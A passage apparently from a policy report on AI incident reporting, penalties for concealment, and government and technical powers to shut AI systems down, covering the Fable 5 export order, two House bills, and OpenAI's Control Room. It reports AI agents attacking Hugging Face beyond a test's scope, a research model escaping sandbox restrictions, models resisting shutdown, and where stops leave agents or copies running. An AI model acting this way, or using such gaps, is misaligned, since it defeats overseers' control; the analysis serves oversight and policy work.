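| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| Super Intelligence Force's directive | Issued in October 2026 | At once | No clear penalty or immunity |
| Australia's planned law | Bill expected in 2027 | Not yet set | Penalties, probably with some protection for timely reports |

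Short reporting deadlines produce early warnings but poor explanations. A developer can report within 72 hours that its agents have attacked somebody, but OpenAI and its outside investigators needed more than a month to work out what had happened in July. In aviation, notice and investigation are separate tasks. The airline gives notice immediately, and the NTSB then investigates, often for a year or more. The FRONTIER Act would create an office to receive reports but would give it no power to demand documents. European officials appear to have started using their own powers. Inshe.tv reports that the AI Office began its first checks on 14 October because of agents that had escaped control.

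In October, NIST (which sets technical standards), the National Security Agency and CISA (the government's civilian cyber-defence agency) published a voluntary guide to training incidents. The guide can't require companies to report incidents, nor can it protect those that do.

A closer model for legal protection is a 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. It provides for reports within 72 hours and keeps them out of court and out of public-records requests. But Congress wrote the law with victims in mind, so it still lets the government use a report to prosecute the attacker. The company that reports an AI incident may be the one whose agents carried out the attack. If Congress copied this protection unchanged into an AI law, the protection would either shield the source of the attack or offer the developer much less than it seemed to.

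Victims may also want more openness than a confidential system allows. Hugging Face's chief executive supports consequences for attacks by AI models and mandatory public reporting of them, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. A reporting system can partly reconcile confidentiality with openness by giving the affected company a full account immediately and publishing it later, without the details that would help other attackers.

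### Punishing concealment more than the accident

If a company could avoid all punishment by reporting an incident, it would have less reason to prevent the next one. Aviation rules limit this problem by excluding accidents and deliberate acts from immunity, and by leaving victims free to sue. A government could also punish a developer lightly for an accident it reports promptly and heavily for one it hides.

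How heavily depends on the chance of getting caught. Let *F* be the penalty for the accident, *r* the share of it that a company still pays after reporting promptly, *d* the probability that the authorities discover a hidden accident, and *C* the extra penalty for hiding it. A company that cares only about money will report if

*rF* < *d*(*F* + *C*), which means *C* > *F*(*r*/*d* − 1)

Suppose the accident carries a $10 million penalty, prompt reporting halves it, and the authorities discover one in five hidden accidents. For hiding the accident to cost more on average than reporting it, the additional penalty for hiding it must exceed $15 million, or $40 million without the discount for reporting. If the authorities discover only one in fifty, the additional penalty must exceed $240 million even with the discount. These figures are invented, but they show why a government also needs outside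 auditors and protected whistleblowers, who make discovery more likely and so allow smaller penalties.

American prosecutors have already brought charges for misleading the government about an incident in cases close to AI. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise's report to the federal road-safety regulator left out the dragging. Prosecutors charged the company over the report, not the collision, and it admitted the report was false and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. In 2022 a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of concealing a data breach from federal investigators, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation.

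The maximum federal sentence for a cover-up can be longer than for a hack. Falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years, twice the usual maximum for a first offence of intentional damage under section 1030. Staying silent is harder to punish than falsifying records. One of Sullivan's two convictions was for misprision, the crime of concealing somebody else's felony. But if an AI agent breaks into a system and nobody has committed a crime, there is no felony to conceal, and a developer that says nothing may commit no offence unless a separate law requires it to report.

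Such a law would also have to specify whom the developer must tell. According to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng based on NBC News, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but made only 27 public. If that is right, the company was fairly open with the state but much less so with the public. Whether this counts as concealment depends on whether the public, or only the authorities, had a right to know.

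Since 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division has promised not to prosecute a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and repairs the damage, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company must report before there is a government investigation or an imminent threat of exposure. A developer in OpenAI's position might have been too late, because Hugging Face went to the police and the public before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own.

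A penalty for concealment can't apply to a company that never noticed the incident. OpenAI could find the Medicare breach only because it had kept records of past runs. A less careful developer that kept no logs, or never read them, would not have known there was anything to report. The penalty would therefore have to come with a duty to monitor agents and keep records, and with a punishment for neglecting that duty even when no accident has come to light.

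## Orders to shut an AI system down

Fines and prison sentences come after an AI system has caused harm. To prevent further harm, someone needs the power to order the system stopped. The US government first used such a power against a commercial AI model in June 2026. It had no law written for the purpose, so it relied on its control over exports.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had built one very capable model and released it in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies under a program run with the government. Fable 5, open to the public from 9 June, was the same model with classifiers that screened requests and sent any touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

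At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). According to an Axios report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to comply.

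Export law applies to users inside the United States because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in Chicago as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the June letter as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm warns that indirect use could also be covered, for example when a company's sales software passes a foreign employee's question to Fable 5. The Commerce Department can impose such controls by writing to a single company, as it did in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China. The June letter looks similar, but the government has not published it or stated its legal basis.

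CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the letter did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones in real time, according to Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). An internet address can suggest a user's location but not their nationality. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running. The users who lost access included the American cyber-defenders whom the government had helped to get it.

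Anthropic learned little from the letter about the government's concern. It understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government gave only verbal evidence of it. The method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak. Testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

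Anthropic argued more broadly that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people, it said, the same rule would stop nearly every new frontier model.

The government's argument is harder to assess because the government cited the jailbreak but disclosed no specific finding about national security. Officials may have had classified information, and they could not have acted three days after the release if they had waited for full proof. A narrow jailbreak may also help attackers find a broader one, and Anthropic expects somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually. But the order did not fit the danger well. If Fable 5 helped people hack, it would help American criminals as much as foreign ones, and the letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic's assessment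 warrants caution because it had revenue at stake, but outsiders could at least test its claim about GPT-5.5, which they could not do with any finding the government had kept secret.

The government restored access in stages. It had loosened the restrictions on Mythos 5 by 26 June, according to a New York Times report that Perez cites. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the jailbreak from the demonstration and regained access for its users on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The government had published no conditions for lifting the order, so it's hard to know how much the new classifier and the negotiations each contributed to the decision.

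OpenAI also delayed a model that June, holding back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It did so under protest, and the government had a say only through voluntary agreements. When OpenAI released the model on 9 July, it was already running the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face attack, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took part. Delaying a release does not restrict what the developer does with the model internally.

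### What a stop power has to settle

Perez thinks the term "kill switch" is misleading because it makes stopping a machine sound like a problem for engineers. He argues that the law has to settle what can be stopped and at what risk, who may order a stop, what evidence justifies the order, and whose knowledge counts in deciding whether that evidence is good enough.

An escalator is easy to shut down. It has a red button that anyone may press, and it takes no expertise to see that a person is trapped. Even this arrangement can fail. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button for no reason can also injure people standing on the steps.

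An abrupt stop at a chemical plant can cause the leak it was supposed to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. Stopping one train affects others, so railway staff have to coordinate. Perez argues that AI agents are harder still to stop. Their activity may be spread over a model, cloud services and customers' accounts, so stopping it in one place may leave it running elsewhere, and a capable agent may resist being stopped.

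In June, Anthropic could cut off access for everyone but not for foreigners alone. The Commerce Department claimed authority under an export law to order the stop. The evidence was a description of one jailbreak. Perez considers his last question the central one in the dispute. Anthropic knew the model best but had the most to lose, while the government may have known more about the threat but did not share a technical assessment.

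A fifth question is when the system may restart. Perez considers the staged return of Anthropic's models a useful example because existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this step. If an order includes no conditions for lifting it, the company does not know what to fix, and officials can hold out for concessions unrelated to the danger. If restarting is too easy, the system may return with the same fault. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes and let it fly again 20 months later, once it had approved new flight-control software. Airlines had to install the software and retrain their pilots first.

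### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez examined about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Two language models from different companies independently classified each case using rules he had set in advance. They recorded what had stopped the system and who had done it or, if nothing had, whether anything could have. In about 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept for analysis, nobody had stopped the system.

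When a system could have been stopped but wasn't, the reason depended on the kind of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear legal authority to use it. With vehicles, robots and other systems that act physically or by themselves, the technical means to stop them were mostly missing. If this is right, a new power to issue shutdown orders would help mainly with deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores. For robots and agents, the law would also have to require companies to build in a way to stop them.

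The 80% figure is not a failure rate, because some harms, such as a fake video that spreads in an afternoon, are over before anyone in authority hears of them. The database also relies largely on published reports, so it leaves out many systems that staff switched off before a journalist noticed, which would make stops look rarer than they are. Using two models guards against the quirks of either one, but they may share mistakes. Deciding whether somebody could have stopped a system also means judging something that did not happen, often from a short news report. The count of stops is therefore more reliable than the explanation of why there were so few.

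Perez also found that more autonomous systems were stopped more often, which he reads as an early sign of the problem with agents. A simpler reason may be that a driverless car crash is easy to see and the car has an obvious owner, while a biased scoring program can run for years before anyone notices.

He then surveyed forty laws, policies and other instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may run again. According to Perez, no frontier developer's safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running, either.

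### Stop powers in Europe, Korea and Vietnam

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build with them. It can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, and it can also ask for a model to be restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A developer that ignores either request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office can hold talks with the developer before a request is made, and if the developer offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

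Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities supervise most AI systems. An authority investigates if it has good reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds that the system breaks the Act, the authority can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the authority can ban the system in its own country. It then informs the Commission and the other member states, which normally have three months to object. An authority can also act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

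This procedure comes from the law on unsafe products, such as toys and electrical goods. It would be too slow for an event like the Hugging Face attack, which lasted a weekend. The Act would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype anyway.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or a similar way to halt them in a safe state. Deployers must suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to consider it a risk. Both requirements are among those the EU has postponed. Perez objects that the Act leaves open who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and on what conditions the system may restart. That criticism is fair to the stop button and the deployer's duty but less fair to the Act as a whole, because the product-safety articles name an authority and a procedure. Those articles contain much less on restarting.

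South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows a government agency to request an "emergency shutdown" of AI services to prevent urgent danger to people, but companies can refuse if they have a good reason. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science ministry order a company to stop breaking that law. The maximum fine for ignoring such an order is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is too little to deter a large developer.

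Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, ties shutdowns more closely to incidents. After a serious incident, developers must fix, suspend or withdraw the system at once and tell the authorities, who can also demand a suspension, a recall or a new assessment. But the largest AI developers are foreign, so a Vietnamese authority could often do little more than keep the system out of Vietnam.

### The gap in American law

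The US government could not have based the June order on Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump had signed ten days earlier. The executive order recognises the risks of frontier models and agents but does not give anyone the power to halt one. Its section on frontier models also rules out reading it as permission for mandatory licensing or preclearance, meaning government approval before a company develops or releases a model, but the order does not address stopping a model already in use. State AI laws mostly impose reporting, assessment or disclosure requirements on developers, and Perez found none that lets officials stop a running system.

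American regulators can stop some AI systems when the systems are part of something they already license. After the Cruise robotaxi accident of October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless car permits with immediate effect and told Cruise how to apply to get them back. The department could act quickly because Cruise needed a permit to operate. The department knew who was running the cars and could withdraw its permission without proving a crime. No American law requires a permit to train or run a frontier model.

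Officials can still persuade companies, and the two delays in June suggest that this works when companies want good relations with the administration. But a company can refuse a voluntary request, and officials do not have to show any evidence when they make one. A law could give the government firmer power and require it to explain how it used that power.

### Bills in Congress

Two House bills from July 2026 would create such a power. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on 23 July, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, came out the same day. It has sponsors from both parties, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office.

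| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order a stop | The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | The commerce secretary, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security |
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened, such as a loss of control, interference with a shutdown, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in economic damage | An "imminent catastrophic risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
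| Systems covered | Those that cost over $100 million in computing power to develop, from companies that offer them to others and earn at least $500 million from them | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those a developer uses only internally |
| Penalty for ignoring an order | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |
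| Review | A petition to the secretary within 48 hours, decided within five days; a federal appeals court | A hearing, decided within 30 days of the request; a federal district court once the order is final |
| Restart | No terms | The order must state the conditions for lifting it, and expires unless renewed |

The Kill Switch Act would first require companies to be able to halt a model's operation, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. Congress did something similar in 1893, when it required interstate trains to have brakes that the driver could control from the engine. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider gentler steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability or going back to an earlier version.

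After an incident, the secretary could order a company to take any proportionate step. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then check. This answers Perez's question about what can be stopped fairly well. But the secretary could not act on a risk alone, because the bill requires a finding that an incident "has occurred", and an order issued after a very large accident would be too late.

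Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could act before anyone was hurt. The standard is an imminent catastrophic risk, but the bill defines this more loosely than the word "imminent" suggests. The risk must be "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. A secretary could therefore argue that a model presents such a risk today even if no disaster is near. But the bill has much stricter rules on evidence. The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. To skip this step, the department would have to explain in writing why there was no time for it.

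A provisional order would last at most 45 days. To replace it with a final order, the secretary would need written findings of fact, including a technical assessment if the department had published methods for making one. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. At a hearing, the developer could see the information behind the order, and the secretary would have to show that the evidence was adequate. But no court could interfere while the order was provisional, except on constitutional claims.

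The order would also have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. A developer could apply to have it lifted at any time, and the secretary would have to answer within 14 days. Of the two bills, only this one properly addresses restarting. But it might not have been faster than what happened in June. Anthropic had both models back after 19 days, while a developer that used all the time the bill allows it could wait 40 days for a decision from its hearing.

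Under the Kill Switch Act, a person using a jailbreak counts as an incident only if it leads to something the Act lists, so the homeland security secretary could not have used the Act against Fable 5. But the bill would not have stopped the Commerce Department from sending its June export-control letter.

The FRONTIER Act would have restricted that letter. The Act would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could ask a court to block any other attempt. But the rule depends on the government's reason for acting, so an official could avoid it by citing a different reason, or by giving almost none, as in June. The developer would then have to prove the real reason.

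Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5, that other public models could find the same flaws, might also have been weaker under the FRONTIER Act. The bill disregards the risk from information that is already public, but only if a similar version is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic could still have relied on another clause, which counts help with a cyber weapon only when that help is "not publicly available".

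A company that defied a shutdown order for a month could owe $600 million under the Kill Switch Act, and $300 million for a single continuing violation under the FRONTIER Act. The richest developers could pay either sum if they thought the model was worth it. The FRONTIER Act's prison terms may deter them more because executives would serve the sentences. Prosecutors should also find intent easier to prove than in the hacking cases they face now, since anyone who had received an order would know what it required.

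A broader worry is who would decide when to shut a system down. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls the Trump administration's control over that decision "the catch". Some observers already suspected that the June order was politically motivated. Both bills require reports to Congress, but the FRONTIER Act gives a developer more protection against such an order because the secretary would have to defend the evidence at a hearing. That protection is limited because the secretary may appoint the hearing officer.

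Neither bill creates a separate emergency power over cloud companies. Perez recommends one because an agent may keep running on rented machines after its developer has obeyed an order. He also recommends a duty to keep systems stoppable at every point where that is possible, to give supervisors and independent evaluators the evidence they need, and to have backup measures in case a stop fails. The FRONTIER Act covers part of what he recommends. Its orders bind anyone who knows of them and acts with the developer, which might include a host that knowingly keeps a banned model online. The orders also normally cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

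Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers selling advanced models in the United States to have a kill switch, but the developer, not the government, would be responsible for using it. This avoids the danger of political misuse but does little about a company that misjudges a threat or does not want to lose revenue. In July, OpenAI already had several ways to halt its agents, but its staff did not understand the alarms, and a law requiring one more way would not have changed that.

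Kennedy tried to speed up his bill on 16 September by asking the Senate for unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse. Rand Paul refused, according to A News, a Turkish broadcaster. Paul feared that such an open-ended requirement would affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for programs that analyse prescriptions. Kennedy turned down his alternative, a bipartisan committee to study the risks, because it would cause more delay. Paul's objection is a good reason to limit the requirement to the most powerful models, as the two House bills do, but a weaker reason to have no requirement.

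Anthropic has also made proposals, but none is detailed enough to compare line by line with the bills. In its June statement, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It did not name an official to run the process, a level of risk or a penalty. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and agreeing on checkpoints as models become more capable. Perez notes that these ideas concern the pace of development and leave open how to stop a system already in operation. Evaluators could still help with that if they were allowed to tell the government what they saw, because officials would then depend less on the developer's account. Of the bills, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to the process Anthropic described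 in June.

None of the three bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. In September the FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Lieu argued in August that Congress had to pass his bill that year because AI agents were already hacking companies without permission (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

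### The Kill Switch Act and the Hugging Face attack

Lieu and Moran cited the Hugging Face attack when they introduced their bill, but the bill would probably not have applied to it. Every trigger in the bill excludes events that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The attack otherwise fits the bill's description of a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. That trigger requires no minimum amount of damage. Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power, and Fox News also noted the exclusion.

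The government has some room to argue, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and an environment that lets hundreds of agents onto the internet is hardly controlled. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or require it to happen in a controlled environment, and a test with set tasks and an automated scorer is clearly structured. The homeland security secretary would therefore have to argue that the attack fell outside the test because the test took place on OpenAI's machines and the attack on Hugging Face's. A court might accept that, though the more natural reading is that the agents were still taking the test.

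The Act covers a company only if it makes the technology available to others. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Sol, which would meet this condition, but it never released the prototype. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If the phrase means advanced AI systems in general, OpenAI would easily qualify. If it means the particular model, the Act would not cover any model in the year of its release, when its developer knows least about how it behaves in use.

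The department could fix some of this itself, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology. It cannot change the definition of an incident, so only Congress could narrow the exclusion for testing.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no such exclusion and covers internal use, so the commerce secretary could have ordered OpenAI to stop both models. But the secretary would have had to show a risk of mass harm, and the damage at Hugging Face was far below that level. The government could have argued that agents able to break into one company by accident might soon do much greater damage elsewhere.

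The Kill Switch Act's sponsors had a sensible reason to exempt testing. Developers look for dangerous behaviour by provoking it, and they might do so less if any alarming result could lead to a shutdown order. But Congress could limit the exemption to conduct that stays inside the test environment and affects nobody else's systems. Under that rule, OpenAI could have measured how well its models hack without risking a government order, but it would have lost that protection once the models reached Hugging Face.

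## Whether a shutdown works, and what it costs

A shutdown order takes effect only when somebody cuts off something the AI system needs, such as its developer's permission to produce output, an agent's passwords, a rented machine, a building's power supply or the chips. The developer can stop the system quickly and narrowly, but measures further down this list are harder to evade and also affect people who have nothing to do with the system.

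| Where the stop happens | Who acts | How fast | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's service | The developer | Up to 35 seconds after the instruction, for OpenAI's research jobs | The job's other code, programs the agent has started elsewhere, copies outside the service |
| Accounts and credentials | The deployer, the developer or the owner of the account | Usually minutes, once they know which ones to cancel | The model, with any access nobody has found |
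| Cloud host | The hosting company | Usually minutes, once it knows which customer | Copies with other hosts |
| Data centre | The operator or the electricity supplier | Seconds for a power cut, longer for an orderly shutdown | Copies in other buildings |
| Chips | A chipmaker or regulator | Mostly not possible yet | Chips made without the controls |

### The developer's switch

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced a system for tracking and stopping the models in its research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

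Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* how a job, such as a training run or a test, is stopped. When a researcher starts a job, Control Room gives it an ID. Each time the job requests output from a model, it sends this ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a person or an automatic monitor has Control Room mark the ID as stopped, and the engine then refuses the job's requests. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions that helps the engines handle the volume of requests. OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay.

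OpenAI put the check in the engine because its research code is spread over many projects and changes often. Gruetzemacher (2026) points out in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that some models have resisted shutdown in tests. It therefore helps that the check does not rely on the model or the job's code.

If Control Room fails, the engines reject all requests until it is working again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule first applied to research on frontier models and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. OpenAI also keeps checking for models running outside the system, after it overlooked a copy of its prototype in July.

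The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. On 20 September an internal research model found a gap in the network restrictions on its training sandbox and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

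With Control Room and an immediate decision to stop, that run could have ended after about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Almost all of those 19 minutes would have been spent detecting the problem. A faster way to shut a system down also does little to help staff who aren't sure whether to use it, which was OpenAI's difficulty in June and July as well.

Some activity can continue after the output stops. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that the job's own code keeps running and can keep requesting output. A program an agent has already started on somebody else's machine would also keep running, because Control Room covers only OpenAI's own engines. A swarm can also do much more in 35 seconds than a single agent can. The 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face could together have done nearly seven hours of work in that time.

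Outsiders can't yet judge how well OpenAI's Control Room performs. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results, or figures on how often the system has stopped jobs and how many of those stops were false alarms. Control Room covers only research. ChatGPT and the company's other public services run on separate, more centralised infrastructure, which OpenAI says already has tools for taking a model down. A government that ordered ChatGPT shut down would depend on those tools, and the 35-second figure does not apply to them.

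### Accounts, cloud hosts, data centres and chips

A deployer can stop an agent without the developer's help by cancelling its access. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises giving each agent its own identity on the cloud platform, so that staff can withdraw its permissions without locking out anyone else. Homeland Security News Wire points out that telling an agent to stop achieves little while it can still use its tools.

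Few organisations seem ready to shut down an AI agent. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports on a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by Kiteworks. The survey found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. Kiteworks sells security software, so it benefits from alarming results. Some of the 79% may have a method they have never tried.

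People can cancel only the credentials they know about. In July the agents had collected Hugging Face credentials, which OpenAI could not cancel itself.

A cloud host can switch off a customer's machines without understanding what the agent on them is doing. But the agent may be running on several hosts' machines, and the customer may be innocent, like the Modal customer whose application OpenAI's agents took over. The host usually needs the developer or a victim to tell it which machines to stop.

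A data centre's operator can disconnect the building from the network or cut its power. That stops everything inside, including other customers' work. Governments could also impose finer controls. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, examine what a worldwide halt would require. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper rates each measure as high if no technological obstacle remains, medium if it needs significant work, and low if it lacks a working prototype.

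The ratings are high for data centre controls, such as switches that turn off chips and limits on the connections between them, and for inspecting data centres and tracking chip shipments. They are low for controls inside the chips, which could confirm where a chip is or block forbidden work. The ratings are the three researchers' preliminary estimates and cover only technology. They don't account for the permission an inspector would need from a foreign country to visit its data centres, for example.

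Hardware may have advanced a little since then. IT Brew mentions Nvidia's Sentry, a product launched in September 2026 to monitor agents and quarantine those that leave their boundaries. But it is easier for a company to quarantine its own agents than for a government to get a control into every chip. Chips also stay in use for years, so a large stock of older chips would lack any new controls.

Barnett and colleagues also consider closing the factories that make advanced chips. They rate this option highly because the factories are few and fragile, and rival states could confirm a closure by satellite or from electricity use. Closing the factories would limit the growth of computing power but would not stop a system that already has the chips it needs.

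### Copies and foreign systems

All these methods work only if somebody knows where the system is running and can reach it. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people had already made copies, and no order to Meta could have recalled those.

How easily a thief could run a stolen model depends partly on its size. A model with a trillion weights needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight, or at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A thief would need data-centre equipment to run it, and authorities that monitor data centres might find the copy. A model with 8 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, needs only 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop.

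Barnett and colleagues hope governments could leave consumer computers alone, but they think monitoring might become necessary if dangerous models had already spread or needed little computing power. They give the technology for this a low rating. Stolen copies would be less useful if models ran only on particular hardware or resisted retraining for dangerous purposes, but they give both ideas low ratings too.

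The remaining option is prevention, where developers protect weights from theft (rated medium) or decide not to publish them (rated high). But open models also give users a fallback that nobody can withdraw, and Hugging Face needed one to investigate the July attack. If a government restricted open release to make shutdowns effective, it would also make users more vulnerable to them.

A government can block access to an AI system abroad and forbid its own companies to supply it, but the system will keep running elsewhere unless the other country cooperates. Gruetzemacher expects that dealing with a system entrenched across the world would require either international coordination or violating other countries' sovereignty.

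### Plans for a loss of control

Gruetzemacher divides the handling of a loss of control into four steps: detection, verification, response and recovery. The response step consists of containment, which stops the system from operating freely, and neutralisation, which removes the threat before anyone relaxes the containment. Computer-security teams use much the same sequence.

His plan covers only extreme cases, in which regaining control is very costly or impossible. The Hugging Face attack was far less severe. If regaining control is impossible, no response will help, so he recommends making that situation less likely, for example by keeping physical switches for the energy supply under human control.

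For costly cases, Gruetzemacher's plan depends on what caused the loss of control. Some losses of control are accidental, such as when many AI systems react to one another faster than people can follow. He recommends circuit-breakers for these, which are automatic cut-offs that are easy to reset. In adversarial cases, where a system is working to undermine human control, he recommends escalating in steps, with higher-level approval for each one, and keeping every step in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

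The measures also depend on severity. Class 0 measures disrupt at most a single data centre. In Class 1, authorities shut down groups of data centres, parts of the network or autonomous robots. Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. Gruetzemacher expects this to disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, and reserves it for when humans are about to lose power over the world.

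He bases the circuit-breakers partly on those at stock exchanges. American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. This works because everyone agrees on the number and trading can safely resume soon. Nobody has an equally clear number for AI agents, so an automatic cut-off would either miss some incidents or stop a lot of harmless work.

It may also be hard to tell an accident from an adversary in time. The July attack had features of both. OpenAI's agents organised themselves unprompted, as in Gruetzemacher's accidental cases, but many joined in after noting that the attack was out of scope. Class 2 has a worse problem, because it requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real, and Gruetzemacher concedes that officials may not reach that confidence quickly.

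Gruetzemacher's rule about neutralising the threat before restarting has more support from events. In July OpenAI resumed testing two days after it patched its package service, and within another day the agents were misusing the service again. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a diagnostic "safe mode" until someone has verified that the threat is gone. Someone would still have to show that no dormant copy survives anywhere. Replacing the network and computing equipment would give almost complete confidence of that, but he doubts that anyone would do it except after a near-extinction.

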